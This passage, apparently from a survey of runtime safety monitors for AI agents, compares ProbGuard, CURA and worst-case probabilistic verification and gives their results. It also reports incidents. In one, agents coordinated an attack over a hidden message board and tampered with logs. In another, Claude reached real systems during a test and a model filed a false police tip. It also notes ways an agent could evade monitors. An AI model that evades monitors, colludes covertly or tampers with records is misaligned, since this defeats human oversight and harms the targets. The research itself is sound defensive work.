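where n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of such moves in past runs, n<sub>i</sub> is the number of all moves from state i, and k<sub>i</sub> is the number of states that can follow it. Adding 1 to each count prevents the monitor from treating a possible move as impossible just because it never occurred in the data. During a run, the monitor calculates the probability that the system will remain safe and intervenes when this falls below a threshold θ.

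The monitor treats the current state as observed, so it has no belief set and models uncertainty only about the future. If a script in the running example read the file undetected, the monitor would forecast from the wrong state.

The version of the paper for an October 2026 conference reports tests in two settings. The first was a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. With θ at 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of every violation, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. With θ at 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but every safe run also triggered a false alarm.

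The second test used a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The monitor could stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop when θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop when θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop when θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop when θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
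| Warn the agent when θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but it also kept the agent from completing more than four-fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. At a threshold of 0.5, warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it. This fits the principle that weak evidence justifies only a mild response, although a warning helps only if the agent acts on it.

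The statistical guarantee on the monitor's probability estimates holds only with enough past runs. For estimates within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, the household monitors would each need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, even a weaker guarantee requires at least 185 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee does not cover the monitors they tested. It also does not cover errors caused by leaving something important out of the chosen facts.

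### Choosing the false-alarm rate first

ProbGuard's users choose a probability threshold and then find out how many false alarms it produces. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, start with the false-alarm rate instead. They studied an agent that operates a desktop computer, using 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success in 64 of them, which is another reason not to accept an agent's own reports as evidence.

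CURA looks for signs of difficulty, such as long outputs, unexpected screen changes and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. It combines them into a score S<sub>t</sub> for each step, which is high when the agent's behaviour looks riskier than usual. The monitor then adds up the scores:

W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + S<sub>t</sub> − 0.5).

A single odd step has little effect, but a long series of them pushes W<sub>t</sub> over the threshold and sets off the alarm. Kumar and colleagues set this threshold using only successful runs. With 95% confidence, the alarm will sound in at most a chosen share of future successful runs, provided they resemble the calibration runs.

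| Chosen limit on false alarms | Measured false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Median steps from alarm to end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 |

With a limit of 10%, the alarm sounded in 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones, so about 39% of all alarms were false. The 31 steps of warning are counted to the end of the run, so the agent may already have made its mistake when the alarm sounded.

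CURA's guarantee is a statistical counterpart to that of the certain-violation alarm, because it limits false alarms but not missed failures. "Failure" here means that the agent did not fully complete the task, not that it broke a safety rule. CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, but none in tasks with documents or the media player, where the agent usually failed quickly and without visible trouble. An agent that read a secret and e-mailed it in two smooth steps could escape detection for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent trying to evade the monitor could also shorten its outputs and avoid the telltale phrases.

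On runs kept out of the calibration, CURA detected 41% of failures at the 10% limit, while an alarm based only on output length detected 34%. The calibration also depends on the agent. The false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers applied the same threshold to runs with a stronger planning model, so a company would have to recalibrate after every such change.

As with ProbGuard, the results depended on the response to an alarm. Stopping each run at the alarm would have reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80% to 72%. Kumar and colleagues instead used a setup in which the alarm triggered a stronger model that could correct the agent during the run. When they repeated 70 of the failed tasks this way, the alarm sounded in 38 and the agent solved 23 of the 70. The agent also solved 23 when the stronger model did the planning from the start in all 70.

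### When errors may occur together

The 4% risk of a violation in the running example assumes that a secret read (10%) and a missing approval (40%) are independent. But approval might be missing in every run where the command reads the secret, for example because the supervisor never approves anything from that project. The probability would then be 10%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest probability of a violation under any correlation.

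In their example, an agent removes sensitive details from file *a*, combines the result with file *b*, and sends it outside the company. File *a* is sensitive with probability 90%, the removal fails with probability 10%, and file *b* is sensitive with probability 20%. The message leaks something if

(*a* is sensitive ∧ the removal fails) ∨ *b* is sensitive.

The first condition holds at most 10% of the time, because the removal fails no more often than that. In the worst case, the two conditions never hold together, so the probability that at least one holds is 10% + 20% = 30%. If all three facts are independent, it is 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. A monitor that blocks messages at 30% would block this one only if it allowed for correlation. The difference can be much larger, for example when the agent runs the same removal tool twice. If the two runs were independent, a 10% failure rate would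 fall to 1%, but the tool will probably miss a detail again if it missed it the first time.

The exact calculation covers every combination of hidden facts that the agent's commands allow. It assigns probabilities to these combinations to make a violation as likely as possible, while keeping the probability of each fact within its known range. If nothing is known about the probabilities, every range runs from 0 to 1, and the answer is 100% whenever an unsafe combination is possible, which is the same result as the possible-violation alarm gives.

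With n facts there can be 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, so the exact method quickly becomes too slow. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' faster method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. The constraints on these probabilities allow every set of values that a real distribution could produce, but also some that none could. Because the method searches this larger space, its answer can be too high but never too low.

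The study tested the faster method on command-line tasks from the Intercode benchmark and on agent runs from ATBench. It left out cases with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact calculation could not handle them. With a 20% risk limit, the faster method blocked the same runs that the exact method would have. A monitor that assumed independence missed 40% of those runs in Intercode and 12% in ATBench. The faster method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. It checks each action before the agent takes it, so there is no lead time to measure. The study did not report how many tasks the agents completed.

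The test used randomly generated probabilities and took the exact worst case as the correct answer, so it shows that the faster method approximates the worst case well, but not how many real leaks it would stop. The method's guarantee also requires correct probability ranges for the individual facts and assumes that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often. This last assumption is strong if the agent reads web pages or files written by strangers.

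The worst-case estimate also becomes less useful as a run gets longer. If an agent combines ten files that each have a 10% chance of being sensitive, the probability that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 100%, compared with 65% if the files are independent. On a long task, the monitor may block every outside message unless engineers can give it information about the correlations between files.

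### What the agent monitors keep track of

None of these studies ran a monitor that updates an exact belief set while a language-model agent works. Han defines verdicts by the set of runs that fit the records but does not compute that set. Solko-Breslin and colleagues ran an exact calculation over every combination of hidden facts that the commands allow, but only as a standard for judging faster methods.

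| Method | What it keeps track of | When it gives a verdict | What its guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han | Records, with a separate check for each kind of rule | After the run | Deleting records never reverses a verdict |
| Sentinel | One graph of the company | Tested after the run, but can work before each action | No errors if the graph and conditions are complete |
| ProbGuard | The visible state and learned probabilities | During the run | Accurate probabilities, given far more past runs than the tests used |
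| CURA | A running total of warning signs | During the run | The false-alarm rate |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | The probability of each fact and each pair | Before each action | An upper limit on the probability of a violation |

Two other systems also aim to separate proven violations from missing information. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for agents that change engineering designs. The framework keeps one list of confirmed violations and another of facts it still needs. If it has confirmed no violations but still needs some facts, it holds the change rather than allowing it. It treats each missing fact as an open question and does not work out which combinations of answers are possible.

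In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model to label the events in a run and temporal logic to check their order. They use the three standard verdicts for an unfinished run: violated, satisfied, and "not violated or satisfied yet", which means that the outcome depends on future events. They prove that the verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect. They also note that a single output may reveal only part of what the monitor needs to know. A monitor with a belief set could handle a doubtful label by keeping a state for each possible meaning until a later entry shows which one is correct.

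### Incidents in which isolation failed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a shared message board that the agents used without authorisation. Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over seven days. These agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are environments meant to cut a program off from other systems.

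A monitor might have used this separation as a coupling invariant, such as "an agent knows a secret only if its own log records that it read the secret". Suppose one agent reads the secret file and posts its contents on the board, and a second agent sends them outside the company. The second agent's log contains no read, so the invariant removes every state in which that agent knows the secret, including the actual state, and neither alarm sounds. The same would happen without an explicit invariant if the company ran a separate monitor for each agent that did not model the other agents. A wider belief set that allowed for communication between agents would have kept the actual state but raised more possible-violation alarms.

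Greenblatt also reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. Successful tampering would void the guarantees for both alarms, so a monitor needs at least some records that the agents cannot change.

Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations relied on a similar false assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The important hidden variable was whether the systems Claude reached were simulated or real, because the same command could be part of an authorised exercise in the first case and an intrusion in the second. A monitor that took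 "there is no internet connection" as an invariant would have ruled out the second case. An independent record of outside connections could have shown that the invariant was false.

These incidents also went unnoticed for up to about three months. Anthropic dates the earliest to April 2026 and began reviewing transcripts on July 23. The models had run without the classifiers and monitoring that the company normally uses to prevent misuse. On the first day of the review, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Much of the delay therefore came from nobody checking the records, and a better belief set would not solve that problem unless someone ran the monitor.

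In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted a false tip to a police website in July. Detecting and reporting this took two months, so detection alone may have taken less time. Both delays mattered to the police, because a monitor's detection delay ends when the alarm sounds, but the people affected have to wait until somebody reads the alarm and tells them.

Anthropic has since added a live classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It thus checks the assumption that the environment is isolated instead of relying on it. A single alarm triggers all three responses, whereas the two-alarm scheme would usually reserve ending the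 task for a certain violation. This may be reasonable in a test environment, because ending a test unnecessarily does little harm. As of December 2026, no company appears to have publicly described using the two-alarm scheme on its agents.
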